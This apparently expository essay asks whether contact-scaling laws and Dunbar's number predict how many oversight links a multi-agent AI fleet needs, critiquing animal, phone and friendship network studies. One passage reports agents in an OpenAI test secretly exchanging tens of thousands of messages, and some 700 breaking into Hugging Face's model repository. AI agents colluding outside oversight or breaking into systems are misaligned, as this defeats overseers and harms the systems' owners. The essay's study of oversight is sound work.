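# Social contact scaling and the number of oversight links a multi-agent AI deployment can sustain

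## The question and the quantities involved

An AI agent is a program that combines a large language model with software tools so that it can plan a step towards a goal, take it, examine the result and repeat the process. Someone has to check what agents do. A company that ran ten agents under one person and now runs 1,000 has to decide how many overseers it needs and which agents each should check. Two findings from research on groups of people and other animals seem relevant. The number of contacts in a group grows with group size in a regular way, and each person seems able to keep only a limited number of relationships (the best-known estimate, Dunbar's number, is about 150). Several writers have applied such ideas to AI, but few studies have tested whether they fit.

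Some companies do run this many agents. *DOCUMENT. Peste 1.000 de agenți AI construiți de angajați* (Grosereanu, 2026) describes the American firm Chili Piper, which uses more than 1,000 AI agents built by its employees and has cut its marketing team from 22 people to two. The business-software company Salesforce reports that the average number of agents each organization activates on its platform nearly tripled in a year. Neither figure shows how many agents each person checks. If each employee at a firm like Chili Piper looks after the agents he or she built, oversight there is split into many small groups, and no one person has to check all 1,000 agents.

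### Three questions that the analogy merges

One question is how many agents a single overseer can check, which depends on that person's time and attention. Management researchers have long studied the human version of this question under the name span of control, the number of subordinates that one supervisor handles directly. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) states that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but is not feasible with hundreds, so the supervisor has to choose which agents deserve scrutiny.

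The number of oversight links the whole fleet needs is separate from the number one overseer can sustain. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents needs one overseer, and an overseer can oversee ten agents. The company then needs 100 overseers and 1,000 links. If the work is risky enough that two people should check each agent independently, the company needs 200 overseers and 2,000 links, even though each overseer's capacity is the same. The total rises again if the overseers need checking, or if somebody has to watch what the agents send to one another.

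Another question is how large a group can become before it stops holding together. Biologists ask this about troops and herds, and Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, asks it about a mixed society of people and machines. Burgess notes that the conventional answer to how many agents make a society comes from Dunbar's work, which ties group sizes to the cognitive limits of trust. Writers use Dunbar's number both as a limit on one person's relationships and as a natural size for a group, which makes the questions easy to confuse.

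The last question may hardly arise for AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in several industries for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, and found that in mid-2026 these companies rarely connected their agents to one another by design. A thousand agents that never affect each other do not form a group that could fall apart, yet each of them still needs checking. Where agents do make contact, the worry can instead be that the group holds together too well for its overseers. The management scholar Tom Davenport recounts a test in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work individually. The agents found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then broke into the model repository of the company Hugging Face.

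### Terms and notation

Reid and colleagues define an agent as a language model together with the surrounding software that lets it plan, act and observe in a loop. Each running copy counts as a separate agent with its own context, even if a company starts a thousand copies from one specification. A *fleet* is all the agents, vehicles or robots in one deployment.

A *contact*, or tie, is a recorded relationship between two members of a group, such as friendship, grooming or physical proximity. An *oversight link* runs from one overseer, either a person or another AI system, to one agent. It exists only if the overseer is responsible for checking that agent and able to intervene, so a log that nobody reads does not count. The oversight links in a deployment make up its *oversight graph*. Links differ in how much work they require of the overseer. Under *continuous watch*, a person follows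 an agent's activity as it happens, while an overseer who is *on call* acts only when an agent asks or an alarm goes off.

The notation for group size and contacts comes from Rocha, Ryckebusch and colleagues (2021), in *The scaling of social interactions across animal species*, who collected 611 social networks of people and other animals. *N* is the number of members in a group and *E* the number of distinct connected pairs. The average number of contacts per member is

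k = 2E/N,

where the 2 appears because every link gives a contact to two members. Rocha and colleagues hypothesized that the number of links follows a power law,

E = C·N^β,

with *C* and the scaling exponent β as positive constants. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log E = log C + β log N, so β is the slope that a researcher finds when plotting links against group size on logarithmic axes.

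If every member can reach every other through some chain of links, *E* is smallest in a star, where one member at the centre connects to all the rest, and largest in a clique, where every member connects to every other. A star has N−1 links and a clique has N(N−1)/2. The company's original arrangement of one person and ten agents was a star of 11 members with 10 links; a clique of that size would have had 55. With one person and 1,000 agents, a star has 1,000 links and a clique has 500,500.

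Substituting the power law into the definition of *k* gives k = 2C·N^(β−1). A tenfold increase in *N* therefore multiplies *k* by 10^(β−1), which is 1 for β = 1, about 3.2 for β = 1.5, and 10 for β = 2. In the table below, a group starts with ten members and 20 links, an average of four contacts each, and grows tenfold twice.

| β | k at N = 10 | k at N = 100 | k at N = 1,000 | E at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
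| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 12.6 | 40 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 400 | 200,000 |

Leskovec, Kleinberg and Faloutsos (2008), in *Graph Evolution*, interpret the end points the same way. At an exponent of 1, the average number of links per member stays constant as the network grows, and at 2, each member connects to a constant fraction of the others (here 40%). They followed single networks through time, including citations between physics papers and between patents, whereas Rocha and colleagues compared separate groups of different sizes. A company whose fleet grows from ten agents to 1,000 resembles a single growing network, so an exponent fitted across separate groups may not describe how its number of links grows. The social networks in the 2021 study had exponents above 1, meaning that members of larger groups had more contacts each.

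The average number of links per member, *k*, can hide the load on an overseer. In a star, *k* stays below 2 however large the group becomes, even if the person at the centre goes from ten links to 1,000. For an oversight graph, it is more informative to divide the number of oversight links by the number of overseers, which gives the average load, and separately by the number of agents, which gives the average number of checkers per agent.

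The two fields also count different things. Rocha and colleagues removed the direction, weight and timing of every contact and counted each pair once. Two AI systems that check each other would count as one contact in such data but as two oversight links. An agent that takes up an hour of a person's day would count the same as one that takes a minute a month.

### Who has carried human limits over to AI

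The most careful statement of the question is in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. It applies span of control, a concept from organizational research, to both the number of coordinating agents a system needs for its worker agents and the amount of oversight people and AI systems must provide. For human oversight, the paper considers it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. It gives no number but lists factors the number should depend on, including the goal, the domain, the complexity of the task, the capabilities of everyone involved, and how much the organization values reliability over cost.

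The evidence for that list comes from studies of human organizations published between 1974 and 2005, none of which measured the oversight of AI. The list is still plausible, and if it is even roughly right, the span of control for agents depends on the kind of work and the tolerance for error.

Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that keeping a human in the loop is possible only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that large swarms should be illegal. These are Davenport's own judgements. The essay's evidence consists of incidents, chiefly the Hugging Face break-in and a swarm of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. OpenAI could not rule out that those agents had drawn on a human researcher's private data. Such cases show that overseers lost track of fleets of a thousand or more agents, but not whether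 the trouble begins at ten, 50 or 300.

Davenport also claims that above the limit, no person *or group of people* could keep track of what the agents are doing. If that were true, hiring more overseers would not help, and ten would be the maximum size of the fleet as well as of one person's span of control. The incidents do not show whether the limit applies to the whole fleet or only to each overseer, because none of them compares a large fleet under one overseer with an equally large fleet under many.

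The figure happens to be close to ordinary management practice. The polling company Gallup finds that the median American manager leads about five or six people and that roughly two-thirds lead fewer than ten. How many people employers assign to a manager depends on salaries and habits as well as on what managers can handle. The human baseline also changes over time, with average team size up by nearly 50% since 2013.

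Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) proposes that companies adopt a new metric called the "human-agent ratio". To set it, leaders would ask how many agents a role or task needs and how many people are needed to guide them. According to the report, having too few agents per person wastes the capacity of both, while having too many overwhelms people's judgement and can lead to business risk and burnout. Microsoft gives no value for the ratio and says that it will differ by task. The report draws on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, hiring data from LinkedIn and activity records from Microsoft's office software. These sources support the finding that 36% of leaders expect to manage agents within five years, but they do not measure how error rates change as one person takes on more agents. The claim that an optimum exists therefore remains an assumption, though a reasonable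 one.

Other writers doubt that the number of agents is the right quantity. The consultancy Gartner, in *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight*, would replace span of control with a "span of complexity" that also reflects how autonomous the agents are and how closely they depend on one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that even one agent strains the person legally responsible for its actions, because it acts faster and more often than a human can follow. On that view, a single busy agent could exceed a person's span of control.

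Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to organize agents much as managers organize staff. He now thinks he was wrong, and concludes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that organizing work is one more thing AI can learn to do. The human supervisor then no longer has to divide up the work but still has to check the result, which may well be harder when a fleet organizes itself.

### What would have to be true for social scaling to transfer

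For social contact scaling to apply to oversight, an oversight link would have to take roughly as much effort as a social tie, and that effort would have to change with group size in a similar way. Rocha and colleagues describe ties as taking little effort to set up and maintain in small groups and more in large ones. The effort of checking an agent depends on other things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents' records as dense, long, quick to accumulate and scattered across components that may change or disappear, so a reviewer sometimes cannot find out why an agent chose a particular tool. Other checks are easier. A computer can check a formal proof automatically, and as Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, people can roll an agent back, replay it or fork it to try an alternative. No manager can do that with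 an employee. The effort per link could therefore vary enormously within one fleet, for reasons that have little to do with the fleet's size.

Oversight links would also have to form for reasons similar to those behind animal contacts. Animals associate for protection, cooperation and access to information, and they weigh these benefits against competition, disease and stress. An oversight link exists because somebody decided that an agent might do damage and assigned a checker to it. This difference matters because Rocha and colleagues found that the exponent depends mainly on the type of interaction and less on the species. They measured physical contact, grooming, group membership, spatial proximity, offline friendship and online friendship. If purpose sets the exponent, none of these six types provides one for oversight, and a company that designs its own oversight graph can to some extent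 choose its exponent.

Finally, overseers would need to face a similar limit. Rocha and colleagues refer to a species-specific saturation point in the number of contacts an individual can manage. Remembering 150 people and following the actions of 150 agents are different tasks, so a limit on one does not fix a limit on the other, even though a human uses the same brain for both. There is no reason to expect the human figure to apply to AI overseers, since a company can run more copies whenever it needs them. But agents built on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes, as Lattimer and colleagues note, so a second AI overseer may add a link to the graph while catching few additional mistakes. This constraint has no close counterpart in friendship or grooming.

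## How the number of contacts grows with group size

### Six types of contact

Rocha and colleagues took 611 networks from public repositories, 179 of people and 432 of other animals, and grouped them by the type of contact the original researchers had reported. Those researchers had watched animals touch and groom one another, asked people to name their friends in questionnaires, logged proximity with electronic sensors, or collected lists of friends from online platforms.

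For each type of contact, Rocha and colleagues plotted every network as one point on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line to find β and *C*. Because both quantities may contain errors, they used orthogonal regression, which minimizes the perpendicular distance from the points to the line. Ordinary regression minimizes the vertical distance.

| Type of contact | Networks | Members | β (95% interval) | C | Correlation |
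|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact | 250 | 244 insect, 4 primate, 2 bird | 2.01 (1.98–2.04) | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Grooming | 23 | non-human primates | 1.94 (1.53–2.36) | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Offline friendship | 67 | people | 1.79 (1.30–2.29) | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Group membership | 16 | 7 fish, 5 bird, 4 mammal | 1.73 (1.47–1.99) | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Spatial proximity | 231 | 88 human, 121 other mammal, 22 other | 1.52 (1.45–1.59) | 0.44 | 0.55 |
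| Online friendship | 24 | people | 1.22 (1.06–1.37) | 0.44 | 0.99 |

All six intervals lie above 1, but the size of the effect varies widely. When a group grows tenfold, the average number of contacts rises by a factor of 1.7 in the fit for online friendship and 10 in the fit for physical contact.

Rocha and colleagues argue that the exponents follow the rule β = 1 + a/4, where *a* is 1 for online friendship, 2 for spatial proximity, 3 for group membership and offline friendship, and 4 for grooming and physical contact. The evidence that the exponents fall on multiples of 0.25 is weak. Any number between 1 and 2 is within 0.125 of such a multiple, and the interval for offline friendship contains four of them (1.5, 1.75, 2 and 2.25). Only the intervals for physical contact, spatial proximity and online friendship are narrow enough to identify a single multiple.

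This sample also makes it hard to test their conclusion that the type of contact matters more than the species. Every grooming network comes from non-human primates, every friendship network from people, and nearly every physical-contact network from insects. Spatial proximity is the only type that covers a wide range of animals. The proximity data for people and other animals do follow a single line, though the points scatter widely around it.

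### Clustering and path length

Rocha and colleagues also measured the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs among a member's contacts who are in contact with each other. If a monkey grooms four others, those four form six pairs, and if three of the pairs also groom each other, the monkey's coefficient is 0.5. Within each type of contact, the average coefficient stayed roughly constant as groups got larger, but it differed widely between types, with medians of 0.94 for physical contact, 0.50 for spatial proximity, 0.37 for offline friendship and 0.04 for online friendship.

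Random links would not produce constant clustering. The coefficient would be about k/N, the probability that any two members are linked, and it would fall as the group grew unless *E* rose with the square of *N*. When Rocha and colleagues randomly reshuffled the links in the offline friendship networks, the median coefficient dropped from 0.37 to 0.07. Reshuffling the physical-contact networks lowered it only from 0.94 to 0.88, because almost everyone in those groups touched almost everyone else, which left few other ways to arrange the links.

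Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two members. The median average path length was 1.10 for physical contact, 2.16 for spatial proximity, 3.19 for offline friendship and 4.66 for online friendship. It rose with group size for spatial proximity and offline friendship and stayed about level for physical contact and online friendship. In a random network, the average path length is about log N / log k, which approaches 1/(β−1) in very large groups if contacts follow the power law. This limit is 4.5 for online friendship and 1.9 for spatial proximity, both close to the measured values. For offline friendship it is 1.3, far below the measured 3.19, probably because those groups are too small and too sparsely linked for the limit to apply.

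Rocha and colleagues infer that larger groups need the additional contacts to keep their structure and function efficiently. In their data, the number of contacts grows while clustering stays stable, but no one removed contacts to test whether the groups needed them. Short paths alone would not require the additional contacts, since a star network, which has the fewest links possible, keeps all its members within two links of one another. A star has no clustering, however, so a group that depends on its members' contacts knowing one another could not be a star.

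### A model of groups within groups

To explain the exponents, Rocha and colleagues use a model in which households make up neighbourhoods, neighbourhoods make up cities, and so on. Each group consists of *b* groups from the level below. With *H* levels, the population is

N = b^H.

The social distance *h* between two members is the number of levels one has to climb to find a group that contains both. Two people in one household are at distance 1, and two people in different households of one neighbourhood are at distance 2. The group that reaches *h* levels up from a member contains b^h individuals, of whom b^(h−1) also belong to the next smaller group. The number of others at a distance of exactly *h* is therefore

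b^h − b^(h−1) = (b − 1)·b^(h−1).

The model assumes that the chance of a link falls by the same factor, *c*, with each level, so that it is proportional to c^(−h). Rocha and colleagues call *c* the cost of making contacts across levels. At c = 1 distance makes no difference, and everyone links to everyone. Multiplying the number of others at each distance by the chance of a link and adding up the levels gives a member's expected number of contacts:

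k = ((b − 1)/c)·[1 + b/c + (b/c)^2 + … + (b/c)^(H−1)].

Each level has *b* times as many candidates as the one below, and each candidate is *c* times less likely to become a contact, so every level adds b/c times as many contacts as the last. If *c* is smaller than *b*, the terms keep growing, and the series sums to

k = ((b − 1)/(b − c))·[(b/c)^H − 1].

Two substitutions remove *H*. By definition b^H = N, and since c = b^(log_b(c)), c^H = N^(log_b(c)). So (b/c)^H = N^(1 − log_b(c)), and in a large group *k* grows in proportion to that quantity. The total number of links is kN/2, which adds one more factor of *N*:

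β = 2 − log_b(c).

For spatial proximity, Rocha and colleagues round β to 1.5 and take b = 2.5, a ratio that earlier research found between the sizes of successive primate groupings. These values give log_b(c) = 0.5, so *c* is the square root of 2.5, or about 1.58. A candidate one level further away is therefore 37% less likely to become a contact. Each new level multiplies the population by 2.5 and the number of contacts per member by about 1.58.

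The same calculation gives c = 1 for grooming and physical contact, 1.26 for group membership and 1.99 for online friendship. For offline friendship, Rocha and colleagues give 1.26 in one place and 1.32 in another. The formula gives 1.32 for b = 3, the ratio they report for people, so they may have mixed two versions of the calculation.

The model's agreement with the data does not test the model, because *b* is an assumption and *c* comes from rearranging the formula. For any exponent above 1 and up to 2, some value of *c* gives an exact match. A test would measure separately how fast the chance of contact falls with social distance, then use that to predict β.

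Leskovec and colleagues had already derived the same formula from the same kind of tree, and they also analyzed cases where crossing between groups is harder. If *c* equals *b*, contacts per member grow only with the logarithm of *N*. If *c* is greater than *b*, each new level adds fewer contacts than the last, and the number of contacts per member levels off however large the population becomes. In their simulations of the model, however, paths slowly lengthened as the network grew, while paths in the real networks they had measured became shorter. Nested groups can produce a power law, but something else must have shaped at least the networks they had measured.

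### Contacts per member at three sizes

The average member of a group of N people has k = 2C·N^(β−1) contacts, where C is the fitted constant and β the fitted exponent. For offline friendship, k = 0.20·N^0.79, or about 7.6 contacts in a group of 100.

| Type of contact | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact | 15 (possible: 9) | 157 (possible: 99) | 1,607 (possible: 999) |
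| Grooming | 4.9 | 42 | 370 |
| Offline friendship | 1.2 | 7.6 | 47 |
| Group membership | 3.5 | 19 | 102 |
| Spatial proximity | 2.9 | 9.7 | 32 |
| Online friendship | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The number of contacts depends on the constant as well as the exponent β. Offline friendship has a higher β than spatial proximity but gives fewer contacts at 100 members, because its constant is much smaller.

The values in the row for physical contact are impossible because the fitted line gives more links than there are pairs. A group of ten contains 45 pairs, but the line gives it 77 links. This happens at every size, since the number of pairs is always slightly less than 0.5·N^2 and the line is about 0.75·N^2. The value C = 0.75 appears in both the preprint and the journal version, though its confidence interval, 0.33 to 1.68, includes possible values. The median path length of 1.10 suggests that *C*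 is near 0.45, because if linked pairs are one step apart and nearly all others are two, about nine pairs in ten must be linked. The average member would then have about 8, 89 and 899 contacts at the three sizes.

Several other entries lie outside the range of the data. The online networks have up to hundreds of thousands of members, while most of the others have between about six and a few hundred. The figures for online friendship at ten members and for grooming at 1,000 are therefore extrapolations. Such estimates can be badly wrong for the smallest groups. Ten members need at least nine links to stay connected, an average of 1.8 contacts each, and both friendship fits give fewer than that.

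### Weaknesses in the evidence

Some of the regularity follows from arithmetic. Kobayashi and Génois (2020), in *Two types of densification scaling in the evolution of temporal networks*, point out that if each of N members has at least one link, the number of links must lie between N/2 and N(N−1)/2. On logarithmic axes, these limits are lines with slopes of 1 and about 2, so almost any collection of networks with a wide enough range of sizes will show a strong correlation and a slope between those values. The correlation of 0.99 for online friendship is therefore less impressive than it looks, because those networks differ enormously in size. The informative result is the slope's position between 1 and 2.

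That position is uncertain for spatial proximity and offline friendship. Correlations of 0.55 and 0.57 mean that group size accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of links. With so much scatter, the estimated slope depends heavily on the choice of regression. A rough calculation from the published slopes and correlations suggests that ordinary regression would give slopes of about 0.7 for spatial proximity and 0.8 for offline friendship, assuming that the correlations refer to the logarithms. Slopes below 1 would mean that members of larger groups had fewer contacts each. Ordinary regression is also biased, because errors in the measured group sizes flatten its slope, so these lower values are not necessarily better. But the narrow interval around 1.52 suggests more certainty than the data support.

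The exponent for physical contact may rest on only a small number of separate groups, although its 250 networks and very narrow interval make it look the most secure. Its insect networks probably include carpenter-ant data from Lausanne. The catalogue entry *animal 12* describes six captive colonies that researchers filmed over 41 days, with contacts covering 24 hours, and Network Repository also labels the data from one of these colonies (*insecta-ant-colony6*) as physical contact. One network per colony per day would give 246 networks, two more than the 244 insect networks in the sample. If these are the same data, the fit mostly compares six colonies with themselves on different days.

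In *A multi-species repository of social networks*, Sah, Méndez and Bansal (2019) averaged repeated snapshots of the same group before comparing the structure of networks in their collection. They also warn that the original studies used different methods and time spans, which comparative research has to take into account.

The ants may have an exponent near 2 because they were recorded for 24 hours in an enclosure, long enough for an ant to touch nearly all its nestmates. *Scaling of ant colony interaction networks* (2023) reports a different result from much shorter recordings. Biologists filmed five captive colonies of harvester ants for 30 seconds each, removed half of each colony's workers and young, and filmed again. They followed every ant by hand and recorded each time one touched another with its antennae. The average number of contacts per active ant was about four and did not change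 significantly, which suggests an exponent near 1. With only five colonies, the experiment could have missed a moderate change. However, the biologists changed group size itself, whereas the 611 networks only allow comparisons between groups that differ in many other ways.

The offline friendship data have another weakness, because most of the networks come from schools, where pupils could often name only friends within the study. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the exponent would fall, probably to about 1.5, if researchers could also record friends elsewhere. For example, two pupils might each have ten friends, but the one at a small school may have only three of them on the roster, while the one at a large school has eight. The recorded number of contacts then rises with school size even though the real number does not.

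### Phone contacts in cities

No one seems to have directly replicated the six-way comparison, but phone records provide an independent check in much larger populations. In *The scaling of human interactions with city size*, Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues (2012) analysed 409 days of Portuguese mobile calls and one month of British landline calls. They counted two Portuguese users as contacts if each had called the other at least once. The Portuguese operator served only about 20% of the population, so they divided each city's total by the operator's coverage there.

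Across 140 Portuguese cities, the total number of contacts grew as population to the power of 1.12 (95% interval 1.11 to 1.14). In Britain the exponent was 1.08. Rocha and colleagues cite 1.15 for phone networks, at the upper end of the Portuguese estimates for mutual contacts. At 1.12, people in a city twice as large have about 9% more contacts each. (Schläpfer and colleagues give the increase as 12%, but 2^0.12 is 1.09.) The average resident of Lisbon had about twice as many contacts as the average resident of Lixa, a town with less than a hundredth of its population.

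The whole distribution of contacts shifted upwards in larger cities, so the increase did not come from a few exceptionally well-connected people. Clustering stayed at about 0.25 in both small towns and large cities, which agrees with what Rocha and colleagues found in their much smaller groups.

The exponent depends on which calls are counted and how a city is defined. It rose from 1.12 to 1.24 when Schläpfer and colleagues also counted unreturned calls. The 611 networks likewise count one-way contacts as much as mutual ones. When cities were defined as large urban zones, the exponent across nine of them was only 1.05, with an interval starting at 1.00. *Wandering in cities* (2015) concludes that this result is compatible with linear growth but that nine points are too few to decide.

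A later study of Brazil, *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data* (Alencar, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), found a similar exponent, but on weaker evidence. It used 3.1 billion call records from one operator to study the country's 100 largest cities. Recorded contacts grew with an exponent of 1.15 against the operator's users but 1.49 against the city's population, because the number of users grew faster than the population. The study inferred an exponent of 1.19 for all residents by assuming that the operator's users had as many contacts as everyone else.

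That assumption is doubtful because Alencar and colleagues could count only contacts between two users of the same operator, and the operator covered a larger share of people in larger cities. More of a person's friends appear in the data when more of them use that operator. If contacts were spread evenly across operators, differences in coverage would more than explain the increase, and correcting for them would lower the exponent to about 0.9. Friends may tend to choose the same operator, which would make the distortion smaller. The Portuguese result is less affected, since Schläpfer and colleagues found no consistent relationship between coverage and city size.

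Extrapolating to a larger network magnifies small errors in the exponent. If the estimate is off by 0.3 and the network grows a hundredfold, the predicted number of links is off by a factor of about four. Xu (2026), in *Partially Observed Sparse Graphs*, stresses that the exponent is a property of the whole network and that a sample does not reveal it directly.

### Networks that grow over time

Links also grew faster than members in every network that Leskovec and colleagues tracked over time, a pattern known as densification. The exponents were 1.56 and 1.68 for citations between physics papers, 1.66 for citations between patents, 1.26 for product recommendations between customers, 1.18 for connections between the networks that make up the internet, and 1.12 for email. Networks linking authors to their papers had exponents between 1.08 and 1.15.

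The networks with the highest exponents consist of links that take no effort to keep. Once a paper cites another, the link is permanent. In a network of emails to and from a European research institution, the exponent also depended on how long a link counted. It was 1.12 when Leskovec and colleagues kept every link since the start and 1.21 when they counted only pairs who had written to each other within two months. They suggest that the full record fills up with addresses that people used briefly and then abandoned.

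A network can also gain links without gaining members. Kobayashi and Génois examined six networks that changed through the day or over longer periods, including email at the energy company Enron, loans between Italian banks and face-to-face contacts in a French high school. In four of them, the number of links plotted against the number of members followed a straight line on logarithmic axes. For the school and London's shared bicycles, the line curved upwards, so no single exponent described it.

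Their model explains both patterns. Each member has a fixed level of activity between 0 and 1, and the chance of a link between two members is the product of their levels multiplied by κ, a factor for how active the whole population is at that moment. With *P* people present, including those who make no contact, the expected number of links is

E = κ·P·(P − 1)/8.

The 8 comes from multiplying the number of pairs, P(P−1)/2, by the average product of two activity levels, 1/4. If κ stays constant while people come and go, the points lie close to a straight line. If the same people stay and κ rises, as it might when pupils go from lessons to a break, the line curves upwards. The number of members on the horizontal axis increases in both cases because Kobayashi and Génois count only those with at least one contact.

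Contacts in a real network may increase both because it gains members and because its members become more active. *The switching mechanisms of social network densification* (2020) examines four sets of face-to-face contacts, one from a French office building, and finds no clear scaling relation in any. An exponent from a network's history therefore does not show how the number of contacts will change if the network gets bigger. A fleet with a fixed number of AI agents could show the same upward curve only because its agents became busier.

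### Links that formed

These exponents describe the links that formed and don't measure how many links anyone could supervise. Two ants counted as contacts if one touched the other once, and two phone users did if each called the other at least once over a period of more than a year. None of these contacts involved a task that a member could fail, so the data can't show whether errors increase with the number of contacts.

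The phone records come closest to measuring effort. In Portugal, total talking time grew with city population with an exponent of 1.11, almost the same as for the number of contacts. The average time per contact therefore hardly changed with city size, and people in larger cities spent more time on the phone. The exponent implies about 70% more talking time per person in Lisbon than in Lixa. City residents could find that time because they started from a low level of phone use. An overseer who already spends the whole working day checking agents has no spare time, and would have to give each agent less attention as the number of oversight links grew.

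## How many relationships one person can keep

Dunbar's number comes from a 1992 study in which the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared the average group sizes of 36 primate genera with their neocortex ratios. The ratio is the volume of the neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's outer layer, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Genera with higher ratios lived in larger groups, and the ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in group size. Dunbar proposed that an animal in a group has to keep track of its relationships, and that the size of its neocortex limits how many it can follow.

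### From primate brains to 150

Dunbar (1993), in *Coevolution of neocortical size, group size and language in humans*, used this relationship to predict a group size for people. If *N* is the average group size and *R* the neocortex ratio, the fitted line is

log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log R.

A human brain of about 1,252 cubic centimetres contains about 1,007 of neocortex, which leaves 245 for the rest of the brain, so *R* is 1,007/245, or 4.1. The equation then predicts a group size of 147.8, with a 95% interval from 100 to 231. Other measures of brain size gave predictions between 108 and 249.

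Because the exponent is 3.389, a 10% increase in *R* raises the predicted group size by 38%. The human prediction is also an extrapolation, because no other primate has a ratio near 4.1. Dunbar puts the human ratio about 50% above the next highest, but the group size of 62.5 that he predicts for chimpanzees implies a ratio of 3.2, which makes the gap just under 30%. He also notes that chimpanzees are the only non-human apes that live in groups of the predicted size. He considers this irrelevant to his argument, but it weakens the case for applying the line to humans, whose closest relatives mostly don't fit it.

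The figure of 150 is an average, not a maximum. Dunbar used average group sizes because a primate group at its largest is usually too big to stay together and about to split.

To check the prediction, Dunbar searched the ethnographic literature on hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. He found camps of 30 to 50 people, tribes of 500 to 2,500 and, in between, villages and clans that averaged 148.4 people in the nine societies with reliable counts. That average is close to his prediction, but he was looking for any kind of group of about the right size, which made a match easier to find. He also cites the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose farming settlements averaged 107 people and split when they reached about 150. They said that peer pressure no longer kept people in line in a larger settlement. That reason concerns how a group holds together, so it is weak evidence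 of how many relationships one member can keep.

Even Dunbar's original theory held that time, as well as the brain, limits group size. Monkeys and apes maintain their bonds by grooming, and those in larger groups spend more of the day on it. Extending that trend to a group of 148 would mean grooming for 42% of the day, while the highest figure for any species was 18.9%. Dunbar thought primates could spend at most about 20% of the day grooming, which by his equation would allow a group of only 72. He proposed that language made larger groups possible, because a speaker can bond with two or three listeners at once and talk while doing something else. If he is right, language roughly doubled the number of relationships people could keep by reducing the time each one took.

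### Counting people's relationships

Researchers have since described personal networks as a series of circles containing roughly 5, 15, 50 and 150 people. Each circle includes the ones inside it, so the 15 are the five closest people plus ten more. Emotional closeness and frequency of contact fall with each larger circle.

Hill and Dunbar (2003), in *Social Network Size in Humans*, looked for these circles in Christmas card lists. They collected questionnaires from 43 British households, which had sent 2,984 cards. The average network had 153.5 members if everyone in the receiving households is counted. In the 22 questionnaires that distinguished the people the sender meant to contact from others at the same address, the average number of intended contacts was 124.9.

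The first average is very close to Dunbar's prediction, but with 43 households and a standard deviation of 84.5, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 128 to 179. Individual households sent between 11 and 149 cards. Each questionnaire covered a whole household, so a couple's list could combine two people's friends. The study also doesn't show that anyone had reached a limit, since a household that sent 68 cards, the average, might have had no one else to write to. When Hill and Dunbar ranked recipients by how recently the sender had been in touch, adjusting for distance and shared workplaces, they saw bends in the curve at about 7, 20 and 35 people. They also noticed possible bends at 70 and 100, which don't belong to the usual series.

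Estimates are larger when researchers count everyone a person knows. The anthropologist Russell Bernard, the oceanographer Peter Killworth and their colleagues estimated that Americans know a mean of 290 people and a median of 231. The mean is higher because a few people know a great many others. One of the team's methods asks people how many members they know of a group whose size is on record, such as diabetics. If the group makes up 1% of the population and someone knows three of its members, that person probably knows about 300 people in all. These figures do not directly contradict the estimate of 150, because knowing someone is a looser condition than valuing the relationship enough to send a card. The count depends on the definition, and Hill and Dunbar mention earlier estimates of up to 5,000.

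On social media, people can add contacts with almost no effort. *Validation of Dunbar's number in Twitter conversations* (Gonçalves, Perra and Vespignani, 2011) analysed 25 million conversations among 1.7 million Twitter users. It counted two users as connected if one had replied to the other, and measured the strength of the connection by the number of replies. The average number of replies per contact rose with the number of contacts until users had between 100 and 200, and then fell. The number of contacts who replied in return levelled off between 200 and 300.

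Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that people can maintain at most 100 to 200 stable relationships, which goes further than their data allow. A single reply was enough to make someone a contact, so a user with 150 contacts could have had far fewer stable relationships. The peak in their data marks the number of contacts beyond which attention per contact declines. Their simulation reproduces this peak by giving each user a queue that holds a limited number of messages and discards the rest. However, the peak's position is proportional to the length of the queue, which the researchers choose. The simulation therefore supports the idea of limited attention but doesn't explain why the limit should be near 150.

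### Dropping ties while adding new ones

Phone records let researchers follow the same people over time. *Limited communication capacity unveils strategies for human interaction* (Miritello, Lara and colleagues, 2013) used 19 months of calls among about 20 million customers of one operator. The researchers counted only ties in which each person had called the other. To find out when ties began and ended, they examined a seven-month window and checked for calls in the six months on either side. A tie with calls both before and after the window had lasted throughout, even if the pair had stopped calling for a while.

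The average user gained about eight ties during the seven-month window and lost about eight, so the number of active ties hardly changed. The figures imply that a user had roughly ten at any one time. The true number of relationships would be larger, since the data leave out other operators and every other way of keeping in touch. About 75% of the ties that a user had at the start survived to the end. Nearly two-thirds of the ties that ended had also begun during the window.

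Miritello and colleagues interpret this balance as evidence that each person has a limited capacity and keeps it filled. A limit would produce this, but the balance can also arise without one if people make new contacts at a steady rate and each contact has a fixed chance of lapsing. The total then settles where gains equal losses. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to see whether a sudden gain in contacts causes people to drop others.

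*The persistence of social signatures in human communication* (2012) followed the phone calls of 24 students for 18 months, during which 18 of them went to university. Their contacts changed considerably, but each student still divided calls among the most-called contact, the second most-called and so on in much the same proportions. This suggests that new friends took over the time that old ones had received. The study does not settle whether time or mental capacity limits how many relationships a person can keep. The two are hard to separate because the time people invest in a relationship may itself determine how close it becomes.

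### A fixed budget divided among ties of different cost

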